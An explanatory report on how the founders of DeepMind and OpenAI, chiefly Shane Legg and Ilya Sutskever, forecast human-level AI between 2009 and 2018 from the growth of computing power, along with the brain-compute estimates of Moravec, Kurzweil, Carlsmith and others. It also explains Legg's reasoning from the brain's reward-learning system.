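# Forecasts of human-level AI from computing growth by the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2009 to 2018

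## Who made these forecasts, and what they were forecasting

Between 2009 and 2018, several founders of the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI argued, mainly from the growth of computing power, that human-level AI might be only a decade or two away. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published a forecast with years and probabilities in 2009. The founders of OpenAI mostly avoided naming a year in public, though one of them sketched a timetable in a private email in 2017. They argued instead that nobody had good grounds to rule out an early arrival.

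They were forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, would arrive. According to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. Legg came up with the term independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

### The people and the laboratories

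Legg arrived at his forecast date before he became a researcher. He told TIME that he was working as a software engineer at the time and had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which led him to the date, and that he took it seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003 and titled his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". By 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he met a fellow researcher, Demis Hassabis. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Legg became its chief scientist, and Hassabis is chief executive of what is now Google DeepMind.

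OpenAI was founded in 2015, five years after DeepMind. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), listed Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Altman was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Sutskever, the scientist of the four, had been on the team whose 2012 image-recognition system turned much of the field towards neural networks. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), Brockman dropped out of MIT to join the payments company Stripe, helped it grow from four people to 250, and then taught himself machine learning from books and from friends who did research. Dario Amodei, an early research leader at OpenAI who later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic,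 co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 study of computing power.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, so he had no part in OpenAI's later public statements of that year.

### Neural networks, and why they use so much computing

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic. A picture, for example, enters as a list of numbers. Each artificial neuron takes some of those numbers, multiplies each by a separate "weight" and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes the result to the next layer of neurons. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 0.4 and 0.3, a neuron computes 0.2 + 0.6 and passes on 0.8. The numbers from the last layer are the answer, such as a score for how likely the picture is to show a cat.

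Training finds the network's weights, so nobody has to write them by hand. The program starts with random weights, runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and measures how wrong the answer is. It then works back through the layers to calculate which direction to change each weight to shrink the error (the backward pass), and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with the next example. Training usually goes through the whole collection of examples many times, and each complete run is called an epoch.

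Neural networks are an old idea, which is why the founders paid such close attention to hardware. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, prepared for a congressional hearing in June 2018, Brockman dated their modern form to the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny networks that solved nothing interesting. He attributed the change in 2012 to computers having become fast enough to train a large network.

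A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The neuron above needs two multiplications and one addition, which is 3 FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A machine running at 3,000 FLOPS could compute that neuron a thousand times a second. Legg noted in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards ran at around 10^13 FLOPS.

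Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Researchers often give it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations (FLOP). Legg's PC would have needed 100 days at full speed to do that much.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 study that Amodei worked on, includes a worked example for AlexNet, the image network that Sutskever helped to build in 2012:

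- One forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, which is 1.5 billion FLOP.
- The backward pass brings the total to about three times that, or 4.5 billion FLOP per image.
- Training used 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, which makes 108 million image passes.

Multiplying these numbers together gives a training compute of a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or somewhat more than 0.005 petaflop/s-days. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

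Running AlexNet on a new picture takes only the forward pass, so training it took as much computing as running it about 300 million times. But popular systems run constantly, and OpenAI believed in 2018 that most neural-network computing still went to running models rather than training them.

The last of these measures is doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows fourfold in three years and about a hundredfold in ten. One that doubles every 3.4 months, the figure OpenAI eventually gave for the training compute of the largest models, grows more than tenfold in a year.

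### Three ways to name "the" date in a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread probability over many years. There are three common ways to summarize that spread as a single year, and they can give very different results. For example, a forecaster might assign a 40% chance to 2025, 30% to 2027, 20% to 2030 and 10% to 2045. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2025. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2027. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, and it falls in 2028. If the last 10% moved from 2045 to 2095, the mean would rise by five years, but the mode and median would not change.

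Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave a forecast skewed toward later dates, with a mode of about 2025 and an expected value of 2028. He explained that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. "Legg predicted 2025" and "Legg predicted 2028" are therefore both fair reports of the same forecast. By 2011 he was giving 2028 as his 50% date, which made it his median, whereas in 2009 it had been his mean.

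### Two definitions of the target

In 2009 Legg forecast "roughly human level AGI". He didn't define the phrase in his post, and he added that sceptics would deny it had happened when it did. In 2011 he conceded that "human level" was rather vague, since any machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The 2028 date now refers to minimal AGI, but it is unclear from the 2009 wording whether it always did.

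OpenAI's first description was equally loose. Its 2015 announcement described AI that might one day match people on virtually every intellectual task. In the Charter of April 2018, a statement of its operating principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman gave Congress examples of such work: starting companies, making business deals and writing books. A year later, in *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems" and kept the rest of the definition.

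OpenAI's definition is usually harder to meet than minimal AGI, so a forecast that AI will meet it by a given year is generally bolder. An agent with the all-round competence of an ordinary office worker would count as minimal AGI. But it would not outperform the surgeons, engineers and lawyers whose jobs make up a good part of economically valuable work, and it might need too much supervision to count as autonomous. A system could also meet OpenAI's definition without being minimal AGI, if it outperformed people at most paid work but failed at some unpaid task that nearly everyone can do.

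### What they said, and when

Several of the statements below were originally private. Altman's first proposals to Musk come from *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI published the emails from 2016 and 2017 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk posted his 2014 warning as a comment on the website Edge. The comment soon disappeared, but International Business Times preserved part of it in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

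| Date | Who | Statement | Year or probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2009 | Legg, blog post | Roughly human-level AGI, most likely about 2025, expected value 2028 | Both (90% between 2018 and 2036) |
| 2011 | Legg, interview | Human-level machine intelligence: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Both |
| 31 December 2011 | Legg, blog post | AGI forecast unchanged; an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years | Both for AGI; a year only for proto-AGI |
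| November 2014 | Musk, deleted comment | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" in five years, ten at most | Years only, and about danger rather than AGI |
| May–June 2015 | Altman, emails to Musk | Proposes a laboratory to create the first general AI | Neither |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI, announcement | Hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach | Neither |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk, email | DeepMind's chance of success probably passes 10% within two to three years, perhaps not 50% | Both |
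| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever, reply | Key ideas are missing; computers may be too slow as well | Neither |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever, email | Enough computing in as little as four years, the algorithm two to four years after that | Years only |
| April 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | The timeline to AGI "remains uncertain" | Neither |
| May 2018 | OpenAI, compute study | Rapid growth in training compute may well continue in the short term | Neither |
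| 25 June 2018 | Brockman, interview with VentureBeat | Too early to know whether existing methods will be enough; "in a bit of a fog" | Neither |
| June 2018 | Brockman, testimony | Unwise to be confident either way about whether the coming growth in computing will produce AGI | Neither |

(Proto-AGI was Legg's name for one system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems it had not met before.)

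OpenAI's public statements in the table contain no date for AGI, but Sutskever's email does. Counting from July 2017, his four years end in 2021 and the further two to four years end between 2023 and 2025, slightly earlier than Legg's most likely year. This is a best case rather than a central estimate, since he wrote "in as little as", and he put no number on what he called "an actual chance" of AGI. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and blacked out parts of them, during a legal fight with Musk, so the published emails may leave out other dates the founders discussed.

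### The four estimates behind a date

To predict from computing power when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing a human-level machine needs and when that much will be available at a price somebody will pay. The machine also needs the right algorithms, so the forecaster has to guess how long researchers will take to find them. Each of these guesses can be badly wrong, so the forecaster must also estimate how uncertain the date is.

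By the end of 2009 Legg thought that computer power was probably no longer the obstacle, so his date depended mostly on how long it would take to find the right algorithms, a search that faster machines would help. Sutskever thought progress depended first on hardware. In his email to Musk he listed several ideas that the field still lacked, including how to build systems that carry knowledge from one task to another, and he expected researchers to find them once they could finish big enough experiments in seven to ten days. If he was right, most of the uncertainty about AGI was about hardware, which OpenAI could buy.

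Brockman's forecast to Congress was almost entirely about the hardware supply. He expected substantial increases in computing each year for at least five more years. He said that OpenAI didn't know whether this growth, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, or whether AGI would require a later breakthrough.

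## How much computing power a human-level machine was thought to need

Long before DeepMind and OpenAI existed, forecasters used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how many operations the human brain carries out each second, plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought in past years, and extended the curve until it reached the estimate for the brain. The two best-known forecasts of this kind came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose book led Legg to the date he predicted.

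### Moravec's retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because vision programs already did a similar job and he could count their instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from there:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
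- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at about one thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. The check is weak because he offered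 no measurement of that efficiency.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he estimated when computing power equal to the brain's would cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, and at that rate he expected such machines in the 2020s.

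Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step in this estimate. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also objected to scaling by size. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would lower the total to between 10^12 and 10^13. Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution can produce either two small neurons or one twice as large from the same amount of material and energy.

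Moravec raised his own estimate over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain and in computers and arrived at 10^12 a second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply that in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. The date barely changed despite the tenfold higher target and tenfold smaller budget, because his newer data showed prices falling faster. By 2009 he had become more cautious. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, noted that he then put the remaining gap at 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought the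 fall in prices had slowed.

### Kurzweil's connections

Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons instead. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each neuron and 200 calculations a second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2023. (Elsewhere in the same essay he says personal computers would get there around 2020.)

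Two assumptions helped make the date so early. Kurzweil observed that the doubling time of computing per dollar had shrunk from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001, and he expected it to keep shrinking. His formula implies a doubling about every 11 months by 2023. He also assumed that future machines would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. By his conversion, a factor of 100 equaled about six years of progress, so without this second assumption the $1,000 machine would arrive around 2029.

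In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take about 10^16 calculations a second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. He used the lower figure for his forecast and again got 2023. Reaching the higher figure would take ten more doublings, or about another decade even at one doubling a year.

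### Why the estimates differ so much

AI Impacts had collected estimates ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). The lowest is Moravec's figure, converted from instructions to floating-point operations. The highest is for simulating the brain's metabolome, the small molecules involved in its cells' chemistry.

Much of this spread comes from people estimating different things. Moravec wanted to match the brain's behaviour with efficient programs. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain itself. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their results for three levels of detail: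 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of the cells and 10^25 for the metabolome. A median of such estimates is a convenient middle value but doesn't represent a consensus about any one quantity. AI Impacts also warned that it had not reviewed the estimates and that some did not look credible.

The current version of the page, which AI Impacts last updated in July 2019, gives a wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. It includes a much lower estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity was below 10^15 FLOPS.

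Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and examined the question far more thoroughly in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, the OpenAI research leader, who was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that senior people at OpenAI took brain comparisons seriously, although Carlsmith stressed that the conclusions were his own.

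His preferred method was to work out how much computing it would take to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. He gave the main steps in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals therefore cross synapses every second.
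- Modelling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS in all.

Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's other signalling would probably not add much to this. He thought 10^15 FLOPS was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10%. Kurzweil's 10^14 connections are at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so Kurzweil's higher total comes mainly from his assumption that each performs 200 calculations a second.

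Carlsmith also revisited the retina, which has abilities beyond detecting edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Judging by neural networks that predict its output, the retina alone might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOPS, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up gave 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPS for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this result little weight, partly because those networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

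A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, lowered his figures and called 10^14 FLOPS a very conservative upper bound. A reader objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas brain activity is sparse, so a card rated at the required speed might still run a brain model slowly.

### What a factor of ten does to the date

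Moravec and Kurzweil both thought that even large errors in their brain estimates would hardly matter. On a steadily rising curve, multiplying the target by ten adds only 3.3 doublings. How many years that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Change in the brain estimate | Extra doublings | Delay at 12 months per doubling | Delay at 24 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
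| 100 times higher | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| From Moravec's 10^14 to Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| From 10^14 to the median of 10^18 | 13 | 13 years | 27 years |
| From 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 | 38 | 38 years | 77 years |

They were right that an error of ten or a hundred times would shift the date by only a few years, as long as computing kept doubling annually. But estimates of the computing power needed differed by far more than that, and the rate of growth was uncertain too. Carey estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every four years over the long run, but every 12 years on recent data. At the slower rate, using the median estimate instead of Moravec's would delay the date by 48 years.

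Even if the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS is exactly right, the forecast date depends on the doubling time. Moravec said that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, which is 17.6 doublings short of that level. Computers would reach it in about 2016 if their power doubled every 12 months, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every 24 months.

A forecast also depends on how much someone is assumed to spend on the hardware. Grace thought somebody would build a human-level machine once the hardware cost $1 million, rather than Moravec's $1,000, which brought the date forward by a little over a decade on her figures. If prices halved every year, a laboratory willing to spend $1 billion would reach any given speed about 20 years before a household with $1,000. A forecast of when a home computer will match the brain's computing power could therefore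 be far too late for a well-funded laboratory.

### Running a brain-sized machine and training one

These estimates are for running a human-level system that has already been trained. Training takes far more computing, as the AlexNet example showed. For a later image network, ResNet-152, Carlsmith found that training took about a billion times as much computing as classifying one picture. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system might therefore be far too slow to train one.

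Moravec had anticipated part of this problem in 1998. He imagined that factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, would do the training once and copy the results into every robot. But the date he forecast was for the cheap machine, and he did not estimate how long the factory training would take.

Carey's 2018 post, which he wrote for AI Impacts, turned a brain estimate into an amount of training. He reasoned that a newborn brain becomes a capable adult brain in about 18 years, so the computing it does in that time might be enough to train a machine to the same level. With the median estimate of 10^18 FLOPS, the calculation runs:

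10^18 FLOPS × 18 years × 365 days = 6.6 × 10^21 FLOPS-days

Carey's "human-childhood milestone" was 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. He rounded it to 7 million petaflop/s-days.

Using the brain's computing power to estimate what a human-level machine would need depends on several assumptions. The machine must learn as efficiently as a person, using similar amounts of data and computing. It must start with similar built-in knowledge and receive data similar to what a child receives. The estimate of the brain's computing power must also be high enough to cover whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence.

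The milestone moves in proportion to the brain estimate:

| Source of the estimate | Operations per second | 18 years of running, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted to FLOPS | 3 × 10^13 | 200 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 6,600 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 130,000 |
| AI Impacts median | 10^18 | 6.6 million |
| Metabolome simulation | 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^13 |

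Carey compared the milestone with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Its training took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which was nine times the requirement based on Moravec's figure but less than a third of the requirement based on Carlsmith's, which came out two years later. The median requirement was about 3,500 times what AlphaGo Zero used. At the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI had reported for the largest training runs, those runs would reach the median within three and a half years, roughly when Carey expected the trend to become unaffordable for private companies.

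Carey's explanation of the median figure, 10^18 FLOPS, contains an error. He matched it to a brain of 10^11 neurons, each simulated at 1.2 million FLOPS with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of how a neuron fires. Those numbers multiply to only 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS. Using this lower figure would cut the milestone to about 800,000 petaflop/s-days and bring it forward by about 11 months on OpenAI's trend.

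The assumption about learning efficiency is a much bigger problem. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game. Carey therefore calculated a second milestone, in which a brain-sized system trains for the equivalent of 300 years, about 16 times as long as a childhood. At the 2018 rate of growth, this would be reached only 14 months after the first. Even this estimate could be too low, because general intelligence might need many more examples than Go does. It could also be too high, because an earlier version of AlphaGo that had studied human games needed about a tenth as many, and simulating a brain may be an inefficient way to reproduce what it does.

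Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take far more computing power. Carey estimated between 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days, an amount he expected to remain unavailable for decades. He doubted that AGI would need anywhere near this much, because researchers could supply most of the learning algorithm themselves.

### Enough hardware, but no algorithm

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, raised the question of whether researchers would find the algorithm. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, which was a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also suspected that the computers of 1976 would be fast enough if somebody programmed them well. If McCarthy was right, the date of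 human-level AI depended on when somebody had the necessary ideas, which a graph of computer prices can't show.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He hoped to get the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design, and he expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to make this practical by 2030. His forecast for human-level AI therefore relied on a second, equally speculative forecast about brain scanning.

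Moravec answered that faster machines had repeatedly made AI work. He argued that AI researchers had been stuck with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, because AI laboratories kept buying cheaper machines. After 1990 the researchers' computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Chess programs had used the fastest machines all along. They went from playing dreadfully to beating the world champion with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. In chess, at least, speed had made up for a crude algorithm. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

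The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these examples were typical. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because they seemed to need so much processing power. Those researchers had picked problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help much. Moravec answered that human intuition needed both enormous computing power and enormous amounts of knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly better machines, but maintained that under existing circumstances computing power determined the pace of progress.

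More hardware could also speed up the search for better algorithms by letting researchers run more and larger experiments. Moravec illustrated the trade-off with a simple model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would have enough power in year 20. If their employer dismissed all but 125 and spent the savings on hardware, those who remained would each have enough in year 17, provided they could make the same discoveries with an eighth of the staff. Ten researchers would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few could do all the necessary trial and error. Hanson replied that the model still lacked its most important part, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines would make successful discoveries. Sutskever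 addressed the same question in 2017 when he guessed that the algorithm would follow the hardware by two to four years, but he gave no formula either.

Deep learning weakens McCarthy's objection, since training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. As Carlsmith noted, a forecast that includes the computing needed for training therefore covers some of the difficulty of creating the software. But the forecaster still has to estimate which abilities a given amount of training will produce, and can't work that out from the brain's speed.

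In 2015 Grace estimated that computing power at Moravec's level cost only about $3 an hour. If his figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Since that had not happened, either matching the brain took more computing power than Moravec thought or the missing algorithms mattered a great deal.

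## How Shane Legg got from supercomputer speed to a date

Legg thought the missing algorithms mattered more than the hardware. His December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, opens with a graph of supercomputer speeds and closes with a date for AGI. He connects the two with an argument about how the brain learns.

### Fifty years of supercomputers

The graph showed the estimated LINPACK scores of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years. LINPACK measures, in FLOPS, how fast a computer solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. Legg compiled the data himself and tried to correct for changes in how people measured speed.

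He also plotted three future machines. Two were already partly built, and he noted that performance estimates made that close to delivery had been reasonably accurate in the past. He marked the third in grey because it was more speculative. It would reach 10^18 FLOPS, or one exaflop, in 2019, and IBM was discussing how to build it from the technology in a 20-petaflop machine due in about early 2011. Legg got the impression from articles on supercomputing websites that this target was fairly mainstream. His forecast of about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 was therefore supported by an engineering plan as well as a trend.

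Going from 20 petaflops to one exaflop in eight years requires a doubling every 17 months. Legg then expected 10^20 FLOPS before 2030, even if growth slowed a little. That requires a doubling about every 18 months through the 2020s. He did not assume that growth would speed up. He had always been a bit sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time was shrinking. He now saw some evidence for it in his own data, but thought the trend was unlikely to last much longer.

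Legg defended the trend mainly by pointing to its record. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that exponential growth couldn't continue for another decade, and they were wrong both times. That is fair evidence that sceptics tend to predict the end too early, but it doesn't show when the end will come. Legg also had his own doubts. In *The Teenies*, a list of predictions for the 2010s that he had posted by mid-January 2010, he expected computers to become about 50 times faster over the decade, doubling in speed every 21 months. He admitted he was nervous about this figure and predicted "major trouble with silicon chip technology" later in the decade.

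Readers of the December post objected on physical grounds. One sent Legg an article claiming that computers could keep getting faster for only another 75 years, and Legg replied that he was talking about the next 10 to 20. Another pointed out that the brain runs on 30 watts and suspected that computer hardware was on the wrong path. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. Cutting the speed tenfold cuts each core's energy use a hundredfold, so a chip could run 100 slow cores on the same power and do ten times as much work, provided the problem splits into many small parts. Graphics cards were already moving toward this design, though they were still many orders of magnitude from the brain.

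Legg had also asked a quantum physicist at University College London about claims that the brain exploits quantum effects, which might have meant that ordinary computers couldn't match its abilities. The physicist told him that the papers making these claims relied on assumptions that essentially everybody in the field believed to be false.

Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". But he never said how much computing power an AGI would need, and his conclusion depends heavily on that figure. If 10^15 FLOPS is enough to match the brain, as Carlsmith later thought more likely than not, an exaflop machine (10^18 FLOPS) could do 18 years of a brain's computing in under a week. If matching the brain takes 10^18 FLOPS, the median of the estimates AI Impacts collected, the same machine would need the full 18 years, and a 10^20 FLOPS machine would need 66 days.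 On the higher estimate, hardware would still be a serious obstacle to training in 2020 and would stop being one only towards 2030.

Legg's forecast didn't rely on simulating the brain. In the comments under *The Teenies*, he guessed that hardware able to simulate a system the size of the brain was 15 to 25 years away. He thought that even then nobody would be able to scan a brain in enough detail to make use of that hardware, because a wiring diagram leaves out the strength of the synapses. AGI by 2025 would probably require an algorithm that did the brain's job with less computing than a simulation needs.

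### The brain's reward system

In 2009 Legg was working at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London, under Peter Dayan, who studies how animals learn from reward. Legg wrote that he had been exposed to far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that the brain seemed to him "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It has a layered system for perception and action, with a reinforcement learning system beneath it.

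A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards or punishments, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. The difficulty is that rewards often come late. A rat that finds cheese at the end of a maze has to work out which of its many turns deserve the credit. Temporal difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, solves this by having the learner predict future reward at every step and correct each prediction using the next one:

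new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward + next prediction − old prediction)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. (Most versions also count distant rewards for slightly less than immediate ones.)

Suppose an animal hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 1. It starts out predicting no reward, and its learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial the juice is a surprise, with an error of 1, so the light's prediction rises to 0.5. On the second trial the tone still predicts 0 but the light predicts 0.5. That error of 0.5 raises the tone's prediction to 0.25, and the juice, now half expected, raises the light's to 0.75. After many trials both signals predict the full reward, so the juice causes no error and the surprise comes at the tone instead.

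Recordings from animals show a very similar pattern in the midbrain neurons that release dopamine. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, but once the animal has learned that a signal precedes the juice, they fire at the signal instead. This match between an algorithm and brain cells impressed Legg, and the evidence for it was good. But Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine Bonuses*, pointed out that the cells also respond to some events that bring no reward, and suggested that the brain adds bonuses to its reward signal, for example to encourage exploration. Legg's list of the brain's useful features includes something similar, "pseudo rewards" for informative cues.

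Researchers still disagreed about which version of temporal difference learning the brain uses. Legg mentioned evidence for three:

- An actor-critic system has two parts. The critic learns how good each situation is, and the actor uses the critic's prediction error to learn which actions to take.
- Q-learning gives every action in every situation a value, and assumes that the learner will take the best action available next.
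- Sarsa also gives every action a value, but it uses the action that the learner really takes next.

If a rat reaches a junction where turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 2, and it turns right, Q-learning credits the previous move with 10 and Sarsa credits it with 2. Legg expected the evidence to settle the matter within about a year.

He also noted that the brain switches between "model-free" learning, which works like habit, and "model-based" learning, which uses knowledge of the world to plan ahead. A rat relying on habit turns left because turning left was rewarded before, while a rat that knows the maze's layout can work out a new route when the old one is blocked. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, had argued that temporal difference learning alone did not fully explain how the brain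 chooses actions, partly because behaviour has more than one source. Legg knew this work firsthand because Dayan was his supervisor. It supports his claim that neuroscientists had a decent outline of the reward system, but it also shows that the outline had large gaps.

Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years. They said yes, and that they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. Finding temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in the brain was a reason to think that it belonged in an AGI, but it did not give computers a new ability, because programmers had already been using the method for two decades.

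### The cortex

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". This folded outer layer of the brain handles much of perception, language and planning. He found it hard to say how much real progress neuroscientists were making in understanding it. They would soon have much more detailed wiring diagrams, but he did not think these would explain much by themselves. Researchers also had only limited means of watching the cortex at work, and even with better tools they would still have to make sense of what they saw. He expected research on the cortex to be of little use to AGI for at least the next five years.

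So Legg turned to machine learning. He guessed that within the next ten years it would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to do the job of the cortex in an AGI. A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce likely examples of its own. A temporal model can predict how a scene will continue, and a hierarchical model builds complicated features from simpler ones, such as a face from eyes and a mouth, which are themselves built from edges.

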